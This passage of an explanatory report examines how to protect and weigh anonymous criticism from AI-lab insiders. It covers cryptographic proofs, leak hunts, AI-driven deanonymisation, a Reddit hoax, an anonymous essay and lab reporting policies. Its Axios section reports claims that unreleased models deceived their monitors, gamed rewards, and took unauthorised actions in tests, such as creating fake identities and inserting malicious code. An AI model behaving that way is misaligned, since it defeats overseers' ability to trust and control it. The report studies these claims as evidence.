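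But OpenAI was not clearly hostile to the first letter. Engadget reported that Altman had told staff OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. Some signers may have been more afraid of the government, which was threatening Anthropic at the time.

The two letters also drew signers from a different mix of companies, and Google's staff might be more cautious about giving their names, whatever a letter asks for. Almost 400 of the first letter's early signers came from Google, compared with only 191 of the 1,134 people who signed the second. Nearly half of the second letter's signers worked at Anthropic. If half of Google's signers stayed anonymous both times, they would account for about 95 of the second letter's 267 anonymous signatures, and only 18% of its other signers would have been anonymous.

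Seniority could matter too. Mowshowitz thought the effort to gather signatures for *Pacing the Frontier* had focused on senior people, who are often used to speaking in public and harder to replace. The figure for the first letter is also early, and the proportion may have changed as more people signed.

The list gives each anonymous signer's employer, so someone could use it to test the explanation about employers. If far fewer people hid their names at OpenAI and Anthropic than at Google and Meta, that would support the explanation. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's official endorsements came only on launch day, so they could not have reassured people who signed earlier.

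### Reporters and lawyers

A critic with more to say than a letter allows can go to a reporter. The reporter inspects a contract or payslip, tries to confirm the story with other people, and publishes it without naming the critic. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* examines 30 anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026, 16 about AI safety. In most of those 16, the concern reached the public mainly through the press. AIWI chose the cases, and some of the sources were government officials, so these figures don't show how often lab employees speak out.

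Reuters reported that an internal Meta document, leaked by an anonymous employee, allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it, so readers had little need to know who had leaked it. An authentic document can be better evidence than proof of employment, but leaking one can also expose the source if the company gave slightly different copies to different people.

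Reporters have to decide how closely to describe a source. "A member of the safety team" gives readers a lot of information but may leave only 60 suspects. "A person familiar with the matter" is much safer, but it could mean an investor or a former contractor, so it doesn't prove that the source works at the lab. One solution is to find more sources. When the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, it cited eight people familiar with the process, so readers could have more confidence in the story without learning much about any one source.

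A critic who wants to publish in her own words can have a lawyer confirm that she works at the lab instead. The law usually protects conversations with a lawyer more strongly than conversations with a reporter, whom a court can sometimes order to name a source. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, told AIWI that people should seek legal advice as early as possible, whether or not they plan to stay anonymous.

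### Cryptographic proof

Cryptography can let a critic prove she works at a lab without giving her name. One method is the ring signature, which the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman proposed in 2001. Each person in a group has a public key, which anyone can look up, and a private key, which they keep secret. Anyone can use a public key to turn one number into another, but only the person with the matching private key can start from a result and find a number that produces it.

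Suppose Anna, Ben and Chloe work at a lab, and Ben wants to publish the sentence "We skipped the safety test."

1. A standard formula turns the sentence into a number, say 50.
2. Ben picks random starting numbers for Anna and Chloe and puts them through their public recipes. The results are 17 and 71, which add up to 88.
3. The three results have to add up to a number ending in 50. Ben's own result must therefore be 62, because 88 + 62 = 150.
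4. Ben uses his private key to find a starting number that his recipe turns into 62.
5. He publishes the sentence with all three starting numbers.

A reader puts the three numbers through the three public recipes, and the results add up to 150. One of the three colleagues must have worked backwards through their own recipe, but the reader cannot tell which, because Anna or Chloe could have produced an equally valid set of numbers. An outsider would get stuck at step 4. If somebody changes the sentence, the formula gives a different number and the check fails. Real ring signatures use enormous numbers and combine the results in a more complicated way, which makes guessing practically impossible.

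Ben did not need permission from Anna or Chloe, who may not know that he used their keys. Using their keys makes them suspects in a dispute they may want nothing to do with. Group signatures, a related method, normally require members to join in advance and let a manager reveal who signed, so this method would be a poor choice if the employer were the manager.

The mathematics is well developed, and Chator, Green and Tiwari (2025) note in a survey that industry has begun to use some of these methods widely. The main obstacle is that few lab employees have public keys that outsiders know to be theirs. If Ben supplied the list of keys himself, he could have made up all three colleagues and generated their keys.

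An employee can use her company login to prove anonymously that she works at a lab. The method relies on a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. When she signs in to a website with a company Google account, Google issues a digitally signed token containing her email address. Her computer can then prove that it holds a valid token for an address at that company while keeping the rest of the address hidden. *Today’s Ring Signatures and Related Tools* describes StealthNote, a site where people with such accounts can post as anonymous members of their organisation.

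No organiser or reporter has to learn the critic's name, but her employer manages the account and may be able to see which outside sites she signed in to. If only three employees used StealthNote that week, the employer has three suspects. Google's staff have a further problem because Google runs the login system. The account might belong to an intern or a contractor. People who have left the company usually cannot use this method.

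Organisers who want to count signatures also have to stop employees from signing more than once. The design by EthSystems limits each eligible person to one signature per petition and produces a total without a list of names that anyone could seize. But *Pacing the Frontier* would have attracted much less attention without the names of chief scientists and a chief executive.

These methods also cannot protect a critic if details in her message identify her. If a ring signature covers all 4,000 employees but the message describes a meeting that only five attended, the lab can narrow the signer down to those five.

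### Access records and leak hunts

Companies often record who opened a file or belonged to a chat channel. Suppose a news story contains three internal facts, one available to 400 employees, another to 150 and the third to 90. If only eight people had access to all three, an investigator will probably start with those eight.

OpenAI has reportedly automated this kind of search. According to a February 2026 report by The Information, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the security team gives published articles about the company's internal affairs to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. It looks for files or channels containing the published information and shows who had access to them. The report relied on one anonymous source, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this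 way. MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside* reports that the company has also advertised for investigators to find insider threats by "correlating data from various sources".

A search like this shows who could have seen the information, but not who passed it on. Someone who heard about a test result over lunch would not appear in the records, while a colleague who opened the file for ordinary work would. A company that relied on the records alone could easily punish the wrong person.

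### Identifying people from what they write

Until recently, finding the author of an anonymous text usually took a skilled investigator many hours. Lermen and colleagues showed that language models can do much of this work cheaply. Their system extracts clues from someone's posts, such as their job, interests and writing style. It then searches a large set of profiles for similar people, compares the closest matches in detail, and gives no answer if its confidence is too low.

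In one experiment, researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and used a system based on language models to look for the same people among about 89,000 accounts on the technology forum Hacker News, after removing names and links. The system found about 55% of them when set so that 90% of its answers were correct. An older method without language models found 0.1%. With only 1,000 accounts to choose from, the system found 68%. An AI lab with a few thousand employees is much closer in size to the smaller group.

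Redaction did not always prevent identification. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Researchers used a web-searching version of their system to try to identify 33 of the scientists who had discussed their past research, and judged that it correctly identified nine. This version cost $1 to $4 per person in their experiments.

A short statement is safer than a long series of posts. In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' comments about films into two profiles and tried to match them. With the same 90% accuracy, they matched 3% of users whose profiles had only one film in common, but 48% of those whose profiles shared ten or more.

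These results do not show how well a lab could identify an anonymous employee. The Hacker News users had linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably less careful than a whistleblower, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes their success rates look better. They also did not test whether a company could match an essay with its employees' messages. But a lab might do better than the study, because it may have years of emails to compare and AI models have since improved. The greater danger may be a false match. Even at 90% accuracy, one answer in ten names the wrong person, and if the real author has left the lab and is not in the comparison, every answer is wrong.

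### The cost of having an AI rewrite the text

A critic can ask an AI model to rewrite her text in a neutral style. This removes favourite phrases, unusual punctuation and other habits that colleagues might recognise, but the facts left in the text can still give her away. If she describes a meeting of five people, for example, anyone who knows who attended can narrow the author down to those five. Lermen and colleagues point to earlier research in which even carefully cleaned text contained enough clues to identify people.

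Using an online chatbot to rewrite the text also means trusting the company that runs it, because that company receives the original. This would be a serious mistake if the company were the critic's employer. Running a model on her own computer avoids the problem.

The larger drawback is that she loses credibility. Insiders tend to use their team's shorthand, complain about particular tools and mention small things that an outsider would not think to invent. An AI may replace all of this with smooth, general prose, and the result can look just like an essay that an outsider generated from news reports. If she says she used AI to protect herself, readers cannot easily check that either, because a hoaxer could give the same explanation.

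If a critic has an AI rewrite her draft, she can prove her employment separately so that readers don't have to judge from the style whether an insider wrote it. A lawyer who vouches for her could also compare the original draft with the rewrite and confirm publicly that the AI added no factual claims.

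## How much weight should an anonymous insider's claim carry?

A critic who proves she works at a lab may still be wrong. Employees pass on rumours and misread test results, and someone who has never worked at a lab can make a good argument about one. How much a critic's identity matters depends on the kind of statement she makes.

### Arguments, facts and moods

Suppose an unsigned post about an AI lab contains these statements:

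- "Safety staff who own shares in the company have a reason to approve risky releases."
- "In March my manager told us to leave a failed test out of the report."
- "Most of us think the company is moving too fast."

The statement about shares is an argument. Readers can ask whether releases raise the share price, whether a typical employee owns enough shares to care, and whether fear of a disaster gives employees an opposing incentive. The answers are the same whether the author is a safety researcher, a competitor or a student.

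The statement about the failed test is a factual claim, and nobody can work out by reasoning alone whether the manager gave that instruction. Readers who can't see the test records have to rely on the author, so it matters a great deal whether she was there and whether she is honest.

The statement about "most of us" describes staff mood, and its value depends on how many people share the view. An honest employee could still be wrong about that, because people talk mainly to colleagues who agree with them. A survey of 100 randomly chosen employees would usually come within about ten percentage points of the true figure. A survey of 100 volunteers could be much less accurate, since unhappy people are more likely to volunteer.

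Critics often mix stories, arguments and guesses about everyone else in one text. A vivid story about a meeting can make a weak argument feel strong, and readers who like the argument may accept the story too easily. A reader who judges each claim separately can agree with the argument, suspend judgement about the meeting and ignore the guess.

The division isn't exact. An argument may rest on a technical premise that most readers cannot judge, such as the claim that a certain training method never removes deception from a model. The author's experience matters for that premise, as it would for any factual claim. Mood can also be indirect evidence of a fact. If most of the people who have seen a test result are frightened, the result is probably worrying. But if 50 people are frightened because they all read the same memo, their fear is no stronger evidence than the memo itself.

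### Tests for a factual claim

It helps to ask first how the author knows. "I read the log" is much stronger evidence than "people on the team say the log was bad". If each retelling has an 80% chance of keeping the essential facts right, there is only about a 51% chance that they will still be right after three retellings.

Details about the company's inner workings also count in the author's favour, but only if an outsider could not have found or invented them. The name of an internal tool proves little if the company once mentioned it in a job advertisement. A false detail that sounds technical may also impress readers who lack the expertise to spot the error.

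A checkable detail is more useful than one that merely sounds right. A liar has a reason to leave out dates, file names and version numbers, because they could expose the lie, but so does an honest critic whom they may identify. Vagueness is therefore weaker evidence against an anonymous source than against a named one.

One confirmed detail does not confirm the rest of a story. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* reports that Russian military intelligence leaked emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign just before the 2017 French presidential election. The authentic emails in the leak made the forged ones more convincing.

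Corroboration helps if the other sources learned of the event independently, as when two engineers each saw a test fail. If both heard about it from the same colleague, their accounts are closer to a single source, although they do confirm that the colleague told the story.

An anonymous critic's motives are hard to judge because readers cannot tell whether the critic has just had a bad performance review or works for a competitor. If the company is publicly traded, the critic may also have bet against its shares and stand to profit from bad news. International Business Times noted that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price in early trading on the day Axios published its November report about unreleased models. Nothing suggests that any of Axios' sources traded on the report, but a hoaxer could try to. On the other hand, a source known to hold a lot of the company's stock is speaking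 against her own interest when she criticizes it.

Finally, the company's reply matters. A confirmation almost settles the question, as when Meta acknowledged that a leaked document about its chatbots was real. A denial is worth more when it is specific enough that the company would be embarrassed if it proved false. Even then it isn't decisive, since Microsoft denied Daniel Kokotajlo's complaint about its testing of GPT-4 in India and later withdrew the denial.

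### Putting the evidence together

A reader can combine these tests using odds. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Multiplying the odds that the claim is true by this ratio gives the new odds. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a reporter gives the claim about the failed test a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4, based on how often companies do such things and how often people make them up. The post mentions the date of the test, which was never public, and the reporter confirms it from an internal schedule. She thinks a truthful author would have an 80% chance of getting the date right, while the author of a false story would have a 20% chance, since a real employee with a grudge might also know it. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4.

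She then finds two more employees who support the claim, and judges that each would be three times as likely to support it if it were true as if it were false.

| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The non-public date checks out | 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One further source | 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Another, independent source | 3 | 9 to 1 | 90% |

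If both employees are repeating what the same colleague told them, the reporter should count that colleague once and stop at 75%. If one of them also saw part of the test records, the reporter should end up between 75% and 90%.

A denial lowers the odds in the same way. If companies deny 90% of false accusations and 60% of true ones, a denial multiplies the odds by 60/90, or two-thirds. The reporter's confidence would fall from 90% to about 86%. If a company denies every accusation, its denial gives her no information.

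The result also depends on the reader's initial estimate. Someone who gave the claim only a 5% chance at first would reach about 65% on the same evidence, so two careful people can still disagree. The method is useful mainly because it makes them specify what they disagree about, whether that is how common such misconduct is, how much the date proves or whether the sources are independent.

### When a doubtful claim is worth investigating

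A claim may deserve investigation even if the reader doesn't believe it. Investigating is worthwhile when the probability that it's true, multiplied by the harm an investigation would prevent if it is, exceeds the burden of investigating.

Suppose hiding the failed test could lead to $200 million of damage, and checking the records would cost $50,000 in staff time. If the claim has a 20% chance of being true, checking averts an expected $40 million of damage, 800 times its cost. Checking would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.025%.

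More drastic steps require more confidence. If delaying the model's release would cost $60 million, the delay makes sense only when the probability is above 30%. With these numbers, the lab should check its records as soon as it sees the post and delay the release once it has confirmed the date and the probability reaches 50%. It would need still stronger evidence to dismiss the manager, because a mistake would harm one particular person.

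This calculation counts only the harm that an investigation would prevent, which may be much less than the harm a critic describes. A check that finds a hidden test only half the time is worth half as much as one that always finds it. Without this limit, a critic could force an investigation of anything by alleging that it will cause human extinction, since even a tiny probability multiplied by eight billion lives is a large number. A claim of extinction deserves attention if it describes a specific fault that someone could find and fix.

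The rule also depends on reports arriving in manageable numbers. Alexios Mantzarlis, who writes about digital deception, told Platformer that fabricators can use language models to bog reporters down with evidence just credible enough to need review. If a hoaxer can produce 1,000 reports in an afternoon and each costs $50,000 to investigate, checking them all would cost $50 million. It makes sense to start with a check that costs almost nothing, such as asking a question that an employee could easily answer, and to spend more only on the reports that pass.

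### How often are anonymous reports right?

The largest body of evidence comes from company hotlines. NAVEX, which sells reporting software, collected 2.37 million reports made in 2025 at 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees in total. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* counts a report as substantiated if an investigation finds evidence for at least part of it. At the median organisation, 50% of investigated named reports were substantiated, compared with 34% of anonymous ones. Both figures have hardly changed in three years.

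A 50% rate means even odds and a 34% rate means odds of about 1 to 2, so anonymous reports have roughly half the odds of being substantiated that named ones do. That difference is real but not large, and in the example above, the confirmed date alone would more than offset it.

Some of the difference may come from what people report anonymously. NAVEX also gives figures by subject, pooled across all organisations:

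| Subject of the report | Anonymous | Substantiated |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 7% | 83% |
| Data privacy | 8% | 74% |
| Product quality and safety | 18% | 69% |
| Discrimination | 40% | 32% |
| Workplace civility | 43% | 48% |
| Fair competition | 52% | 33% |

People tend to give their names when they report things that are easy to confirm, such as a data leak, and to withhold them when they accuse a colleague of bad behaviour. A discrimination complaint is hard to substantiate even when the person making it is named. A researcher would have to compare named and anonymous reports on the same subject to find out how much anonymity itself matters.

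At the median organisation, 71% of reports made through a website are anonymous, compared with 50% of those made by telephone. Yet the web reports have a higher substantiation rate, 39% against 33%, perhaps because people set out the facts more fully in writing.

An anonymous report can also fail because investigators can't question the reporter. In the median organisation, only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system to follow up. The 34% substantiation rate is hard to interpret because NAVEX leaves out cases closed for lack of information. Suppose an organisation receives 100 anonymous reports and closes 20 for that reason. If it substantiates 34% of the other 80, it has confirmed 27 of the 100. But some of the 20 may also have been true, so the share that were true could be as high as 47%.

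A claim can also be true without being substantiated, because the organisation usually investigates itself and some kinds of misconduct leave little evidence. Investigators substantiated only 16% of complaints of retaliation. Many of the rest may have been mistaken, but a manager who punishes someone for speaking up rarely writes down the reason.

The hotline figures are a poor starting point for judging a claim about a dangerous AI model. Product quality and safety accounted for only 0.69% of reports, while personnel complaints made up a large share. These reports also went privately to an employer, whereas a public post can win its author attention. The figures are better evidence against dismissing anonymous reports outright. About a third of the anonymous reports that investigators could resolve were at least partly right. Anonymity is also normal among people who report. Safecall (2026),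 another hotline provider, found that 56% of its cases were anonymous, close to NAVEX's median of 55%.

### Do investigators take anonymous reports seriously?

An anonymous report can be accurate and still achieve nothing if the person who receives it doesn't believe it. The best-known experiment on this question is unusable. *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats* (Hunton and Rose, 2011) reported on 83 members of company audit committees, who found anonymous allegations less credible and gave them fewer resources. If true, this would have been a problem for American law, which requires listed companies to offer employees an anonymous channel to those same committees.

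The journal retracted the paper in 2015. According to Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015), James Hunton's university had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge. He had also produced the data for this paper, and when asked, he gave no evidence that they were real. His co-author, Jacob Rose, had requested the retraction in July 2014, a day or two after receiving the university's report. Nobody has shown that the paper's conclusion is false, but the paper should not change anyone's estimate.

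Hunton was a professor who published under his own name in a respected journal, and the publisher promoted his findings in a press release. But readers could not see the data, and knowing who he was did not make up for that.

A separate study that did not involve Hunton, *Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (2012), still stands. Guthrie, Norman and Rose gave allegations of false financial reporting to 79 heads and deputy heads of internal audit, the department that checks a company's own controls. Some received an allegation from an anonymous source and others from a named one. The wrongdoer had either exploited serious weaknesses in the company's controls, which would reflect badly on the auditors themselves, or bypassed the controls.

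The auditors rated the anonymous allegations as significantly less credible. They also put more resources into allegations that someone had exploited weaknesses, even though an investigation might embarrass them. So they did not simply suppress bad news about their own work, though they may have wanted to find the problem before anyone else did.

The gap in the hotline figures makes it reasonable to give anonymous claims somewhat less weight. The allegations in the experiment were fictional, so Guthrie and colleagues could not test whether the auditors discounted the anonymous ones by the right amount. Auditors also know what evidence an accounting fraud leaves behind. A director told that a model is deceiving its monitors may not know where to look, and could find the claim easier to dismiss because it is anonymous.

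### The delivery-app hoax

In early January 2026, a Reddit user who claimed to be a software engineer about to leave an unnamed food delivery company accused it of cheating its drivers. He wrote that its software gave each driver a "desperation score". Drivers who quickly accepted badly paid orders got a high score, he said, and the system then stopped showing them well-paid ones. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it got more than 36 million views on X.

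Casey Newton of Platformer contacted the author and asked for proof of his identity. The author sent a photo of an Uber Eats staff badge with the name hidden and, the next morning, an 18-page technical document marked "Confidential" and full of charts and formulas. Newton admits the document fooled him at first.

Newton then asked whether any current or former colleague could help him understand the document, and the author replied, "Not really." Newton also uploaded the picture of the badge to Gemini, Google's AI model, which can detect an invisible watermark in images that Google's tools produce. The check indicated that Google's AI had generated or edited most or all of the picture. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the author said goodbye and deleted his account.

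An expert could spot weaknesses in the document. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company told Newton that firms like Uber write narrowly focused papers about the results of their experiments and don't put sinister plans in writing. The document also supported every accusation in the post, including ones about avoiding regulators that didn't belong in a paper on software design. People in a company write documents to get their own work done, so a real one would rarely support an accuser's whole case.

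Newton observes that such a document would once have seemed highly credible because it would have taken so long to forge. If, for illustration, 60% of real insiders can supply an internal document and only 5% of hoaxers would forge one, receiving a document multiplies the odds that the source is a real insider by 12. If AI lets half of all hoaxers send one, it multiplies those odds by only 1.2. Asking for a colleague who will speak has kept more of its value as a test, since a hoaxer would have to invent another person who can answer questions live.

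The post's popularity was not evidence that it was true, because the people who upvoted it had no knowledge of the company. It was plausible partly because delivery companies had done similar things. For instance, DoorDash had taken drivers' tips, and Uber had used a secret tool called Greyball to evade regulators. *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* (Jones, 2026) reports that some news outlets treated the allegations as credible before journalists exposed the evidence as fake.

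Once the post was exposed as a hoax, a reader's opinion of delivery companies should have gone back to roughly what it was before. Uber Eats and DoorDash both denied doing what the post described. The fake badge gives no reason to believe that any company scores its drivers' desperation, but it doesn't show that none does. It is also little evidence of how many other anonymous insiders are frauds. It is a good reason to stop treating a badge photo or a long technical document as proof.

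### *The Possessed Machines*

In the same month, an anonymous author who claimed to have left an AI lab in early 2024 published a long online essay, *The Possessed Machines*. It criticises the culture of AI companies and of people who work on AI safety by drawing on Dostoevsky's novel *Demons*, in which a circle of revolutionaries ruins a provincial town.

One idea it criticizes is the "pivotal act", an action by a powerful AI system that permanently prevents certain catastrophes. The usual example is using a safe AI to stop anyone else from building an unsafe one. The author concedes that the reasoning is consistent: if unsafe AI could destroy humanity, and more AI projects make unsafe AI more likely, then preventing other projects reduces the danger. But one entity would then control all AI development with no check on its power. The author calls this conclusion "monstrous" and infers that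 one of the premises must be wrong.

*Problems with "The Possessed Machines"*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the author never identifies the faulty premise. A commenter replied that people can reject a proof that 1 equals 0 before they find the mistake in it, and that an unbearable conclusion can be a similar warning. The comparison only partly holds, because everyone agrees that 1 does not equal 0, whereas some people would accept a monopoly on AI if the alternative were extinction. The author would have a stronger case if they attacked a specific premise, such as the assumption that only a monopoly, and not a treaty with several independent inspectors, could prevent unsafe AI.

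Whether the author ever worked at a lab matters for the essay's statements of fact, but not for this dispute. The author recalls meetings where everyone knew that a planned release was risky and nobody would stop it, and writes that many of the people making key decisions are morally "damaged". The essay gives no company, date or model for these meetings, so nobody can check the account of them.

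Readers soon began to doubt that the author was an insider. The text sounded AI-written, and after people pointed this out, a notice appeared at the bottom of the page on 24 January. It said that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had rewritten a handwritten original sentence by sentence to hide the author's style. The critique's author did not believe this, and counted 31 uses of "genuine" or "genuinely" in about 17,000 words. Another reader noticed that the chapter numbers jumped from 18 to 21. A third found the dates odd, because the essay's author claimed to have written it in the months after leaving in early 2024, but Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025.

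Most of these clues are about how the author produced the text, not where they worked. An insider could have written a draft in 2024, rewritten it with AI much later and cut some chapters that might have identified them. The late notice counts slightly against the author, because someone who planned the rewriting as a disguise would probably have explained it from the start.

A more serious objection in the critique is that the essay contains no inside information. Anyone who had followed the public debate closely could have written it. But an honest insider who had removed every identifying fact might have written much the same text, so the lack of inside information hardly helps readers tell an insider from an outsider. They should remain about as unsure whether the author worked at a lab as they would be with any stranger who claimed it. If the author did work at one, a lawyer could confirm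 it without naming them.

The essay also claims that researchers at rival labs share a single culture in which some ideas are unthinkable, including the idea that AI development should stop. People with a known history at the labs are better placed to judge this. In the online discussion, one former lab employee found the description of the companies fairly accurate. A current employee disagreed, saying that colleagues commonly held views close to some of the supposedly forbidden ones. By the end of the year, insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic were telling reporters that training should stop, so by then the idea was not unthinkable.

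Some readers may have trusted the essay because of how it looked. One commenter thought its elegant, bookish web page had charmed many people into giving the arguments more leeway than they deserved. Others suspected an AI model had helped design the page. A handsome layout, like an 18-page document, used to show that somebody had spent time on a text, but AI has made such a layout much easier to produce.

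### The Axios report on unreleased models

The Axios report of 24 November 2026 is much stronger evidence than the essay or the Reddit post. More than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to Axios reporters, who presumably knew their identities. Both companies had a chance to reply. But the report contains several kinds of statement, and the number of sources does not support them all equally.

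The most consequential factual claim was that some internal models deceived the people monitoring them. The coverage does not make clear how many sources supported it. The claim would be close to certain if five engineers had each examined different test records, but it would rest mostly on one engineer if only that engineer had seen the records and 20 colleagues had heard about them.

The way labs train models gives good reason to think such behaviour is possible. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* explains that labs use reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through repeated attempts and rewards, and that a more capable model can get better at manipulating the rewards. A model that earns a reward whenever its explanation satisfies a monitor may learn to write satisfying explanations, whether or not they are true. Anyone can assess this argument, and it raises the starting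 probability that such a claim is true, but it doesn't show that a particular model behaved this way.

Other evidence, such as the Hugging Face attack, supports the report's related claim that labs have struggled to control these systems during tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). These included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. METR had also found Anthropic's monitoring weaker than it looked from outside. None of this depends on Axios' anonymous sources. It makes failures of control very credible, but it isn't direct evidence that the newest models deceive their monitors.

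The sources' claim that unreleased models are far more capable than public ones also has support that outsiders can examine. Daily Sabah reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

A lab may hold back a model because it is dangerous, but also because it is expensive to run or because a better one is nearly ready. When Anthropic disclosed its Model 2 in August, it told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never intends to release.

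The companies' replies help only modestly in judging the claim. Neither company has reportedly denied that its models deceived monitors, although Anthropic, whose shares had just begun trading, had a strong reason to deny it if it was false. But both replies were about release decisions, and companies often avoid discussing unreleased products. Business Today also reported that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security. That confirms the company was worried enough to accept a delay, but the added security could have been meant either to stop thieves or to contain a model.

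The Axios story's account of the mood among researchers fits a pattern that had been building for months. In August, Axios quoted one unnamed source on "a lot of real concern" among researchers. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon wrote, on leaving Anthropic in September, that executives and senior researchers who choose sensible phrasing for the press express fear in private. His colleagues Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly supported him, and Fortune (2026) quoted Marks as saying that current methods can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". Because these three are named, readers can take their jobs and motives into account, and their statements make it hard to argue that Axios invented or badly exaggerated the concern.

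The two dozen sources do not show how common the concern is. OpenAI and Anthropic together employ about 15,000 people, so the sources amount to around 0.2% of the workforce, and some may not have been employees. Reporters look for people with something to say, and worried staff are more likely to answer. Coxon had just resigned, while Hubinger and Marks lead safety teams and think about what could go wrong as part of their job. The share of staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, about a tenth at Anthropic and a smaller share at OpenAI, is a better guide to how common the concern is, though that statement was milder and some worried employees will not have signed it. A reader can be confident that a substantial group of well-informed staff is alarmed, but not that most staff are.

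One researcher told Axios that if models become smarter than people, they "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", International Business Times reported. The researcher's experience gives this forecast some weight. The conclusion that labs should stop training new models also depends on what competitors would do and how much risk is worth taking for faster progress in medicine and science. The two dozen anonymous insiders have no special authority on those questions, and readers can judge their reasons as they would anyone else's.

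## How should a lab handle anonymous criticism?

An AI lab can usually find out whether an anonymous claim about it is true, while outsiders can only estimate. The lab has the test records and messages, and it employs the people involved. Its reporting policy affects whether anyone investigates and what happens to the person who spoke up. OpenAI has published the fullest such policy.

### What OpenAI promises its staff

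OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It mentions former employees only in an appendix for the European Union, so someone who resigns in San Francisco and then reports a danger can't tell whether the policy protects them.

OpenAI distinguishes misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means a breach of law or company policy, or a health and safety risk at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include a failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, a gap in a launch process and weak monitoring. This definition covers far more than the dangers addressed by California's SB 53, because it includes small harms and legal conduct.

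OpenAI's staff can report misconduct to a manager, HR, the legal department or the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI (2026) dates the line to April 2024, two months before the Right to Warn letter, so the letter cannot have prompted it. OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion, because judging them takes a lot of context. Anyone uncomfortable with that can go to the compliance team, which checks that the company follows the law and its own rules, or use the Integrity Line, which the same team manages. OpenAI promises that it cannot see the technical data that would identify an anonymous reporter. It can send questions to the reporter through the line without learning who the reporter is.

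OpenAI's next steps depend on how it classifies the report. For misconduct, it aims to reply within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It checks for conflicts of interest before assigning the case, then gathers documents and interviews people. It reviews safety concerns in a process that is "not considered a formal investigation". The compliance team and technical experts ask whether the right people made the decision with enough information. If so, they can close the matter; otherwise, they can pass it to senior leaders or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI sets no deadline for this review.

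Suppose a team skips a test that the Preparedness Framework requires. If it did so deliberately, the policy treats this as misconduct and OpenAI should investigate. If the team forgot, it is a safety concern, which gets only a review. But nobody can know which it was until someone has investigated.

OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone. It protects people who reasonably believed what they reported, even if they turn out to be wrong, but not those who knowingly make false reports. It also does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation. A company needs to be able to tell a whistleblower that their work is poor, but a vindictive manager would describe a retaliatory review the same way.

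Staff may also go to public authorities without telling OpenAI first. Outside the EU appendix, the policy offers no protection for going to a journalist. Yet when the Future of Life Institute asked companies in late 2025 whether they protected disclosures to outsiders such as regulators and journalists, OpenAI chose "broadly protected". Its note on that answer mentioned only government agencies.

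The policy also lists using "non-approved communication channels" as an example of misconduct. OpenAI therefore had this rule in writing more than eight months before it dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had used Signal. However, the policy does not name the approved apps.

### How the labs compare

AIWI had reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy and discussed it with the company. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by AIWI, found that the new version at least partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI welcomed the separate category for safety concerns and the promise that, in some types of cases, OpenAI would check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes.

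AIWI also found that OpenAI had not written down several things SB 53 requires, including monthly updates to the reporter and quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may do these things anyway, but an employee deciding whether to speak can rely only on the written policy. The policy also doesn't offer an appeal or explain how independent the compliance team is from executives.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scores companies' policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, based on international standards and on needs specific to AI. The table combines the index's findings with the companies' answers to its surveys. The earlier scores come from the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

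| Company | What the public can read | What staff can report, and how | Score, Nov 2025 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Misconduct and AI safety concerns; anonymous line | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy; a broader one is internal | Breaches of the safety policy, through an anonymous channel; other misconduct under the internal policy | 4.7 | 5.7 |
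| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Breaches of law and of its safety framework, lawful dangers, misleading statements; anonymous reporting with technical protection | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Meta | A summary in its code of conduct | General complaints; in mid-2026 it was still writing a procedure for AI dangers | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | No policy | Breaches of law; anonymous reporting, but no stated technical protection | 1.0 | 1.0 |
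| Microsoft | Yearly statistics on reports | Not assessed | – | – |

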